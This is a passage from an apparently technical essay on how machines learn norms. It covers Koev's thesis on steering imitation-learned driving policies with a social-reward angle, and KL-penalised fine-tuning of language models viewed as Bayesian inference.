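Part of the difficulty is that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a rule that agents follow at least some high share of the time. The engineer's rule, with 60% compliance, therefore counts as a norm only if the required share is 60% or less. This definition suits conventions, which lapse when people stop following them, but it suits laws badly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could turn legal texts into a prior over norms. A written law would then start with a high probability, but under this definition enough violations would still remove it.

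Agents that act on inferred norms also change the evidence other agents learn from. When three newcomers learned only from one another, they converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. An agent that wrongly believed in a norm began to follow it, which gave the others reason to believe in it too. The same could happen to a fleet of cars that learned norms from traffic made up largely of its own cars.

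### Choosing which drivers to imitate

Koev's thesis takes the norm from the designer and everything else from the demonstrations. It points out that a policy learned from mixed traffic reflects what a car can do and not what it should do, because considerate and aggressive drivers both reach their destinations. The thesis builds on IQ-Learn, an imitation method that infers a reward from demonstrations without learning it as a separate network. Koev adds a penalty on the squared difference between that reward and a target,

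$$R_{\text{target}} = \cos(\alpha)\, R_{\text{own}} + \sin(\alpha)\, R_{\text{social}},$$

where R_own rewards the car's own progress and R_social falls when the car forces others to brake. At an angle α of 0° the car cares only about itself, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about others. The penalty has the form of a Gaussian prior centred on the target. It is an average over the data, though, like the imitation loss itself, so extra demonstrations don't make it fade.

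The demonstrations came from simulated drivers, a third of them trained at each angle. Koev trained on the same mixture every time and changed only the target. The table shows how attempts to cross a simulated junction ended. The last column, calculated from the others, gives collisions as a share of attempts that ended in a collision or an arrival.

| Target | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Collisions among completed attempts |
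|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% | 43% |
| 0° (selfish) | 29% | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| 45° (prosocial) | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| 90° (altruistic) | 11% | 1% | 88% | 92% |

The target clearly changes behaviour. Koev recommends the prosocial setting as the best compromise because it has fewer collisions than the selfish one. But the last column shows that nearly all of this difference arises because the prosocial car crossed less often. Once the car committed to crossing, it was about as likely to crash under either setting. The altruistic car mostly stood still and almost always crashed when it moved. Since the simulated experts also collided in at least a quarter of their attempts, the experiment is evidence that a designer can steer imitation, but not that the resulting behaviour is safe.

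Koev calls the choice of angle a political decision. Passengers want to arrive quickly, and a delivery company gains from a selfish setting while other road users bear the extra risk. The social reward counts only other vehicles, so it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who are also affected. Crowdsourced data can also leave people out. Helou and colleagues accepted only annotators who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, so people who never drive had no say in how closely a car may pass them.

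Others can at least check an explicit setting. Koev measured the angle each trained car actually displayed, which was 0° for the selfish target, 30° for the prosocial one and 131° for the altruistic one. When a prior is learned from a labelled rule, the equivalent choices are in two places, the labelling program and the coefficient that sets the prior's strength. A regulator who sees only the program knows which rule the builders chose, but not how many violations would override it.

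### Language models and written principles

Language models raise the same question of prediction and conduct. A pretrained model predicts the text that people write, including insults. To change what it writes itself, developers commonly fine-tune it on a reward r(x) that scores each text x, often from a second model trained on people's preferences. If they maximise the reward alone, the best solution is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π₀:

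$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats for an agent's whole sequence of states, consists of rewriting the objective as

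$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is constant and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood.

Suppose a pretrained model would answer a complaint rudely 90% of the time and politely 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a rude one. The polite answer's probability rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.2. For a rule without exceptions, such as never cursing, Korbak and colleagues multiply π₀ by zero for every text that breaks the rule and by one for every other text. (Their definition mistakenly swaps the one and the zero.) This hard constraint leaves the relative probabilities of all permitted texts unchanged.

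Here human behaviour is the prior, and the norm enters as evidence with a weight set by β. This reverses the order in a knowledge prior, where the norm comes first and behaviour can override it. A larger collection of human text doesn't dilute the norm. But the evidence is a score that the developers chose, so the posterior describes how they want the model to write rather than a belief about the world. The posterior also inherits disagreements about the norm. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, two annotators agreed on which text was better only 68% to 72% of the time.

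In practice, the explicit penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training with the penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from π₀. In work the paper cites, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the learned reward at the same distance, but no higher on the true reward it is meant to approximate.

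Developers can come closer to a knowledge task by training a model first on documents that describe principles and then on examples of behaviour. As with the drivable-surface rule, the model learns the norm before it sees the examples. Unlike a knowledge task, however, the first stage passes on a single setting of the weights rather than a distribution over them. Nothing records which weights the principles depend on, so later training can overwrite the principles, as it can after any pre-training without a penalty, and nobody can calculate how many examples the principles are equivalent to.

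The KL penalty doesn't fill this gap, because its prior is over texts. It compares the two models on the texts that the new one produces during fine-tuning. If the principles cover a situation that never comes up in those texts, the penalty does nothing to preserve what the model learned about it from the documents. A quadratic penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation, with precisions measured on the documents, would protect the weights directly and make the first stage a knowledge prior in the full sense.
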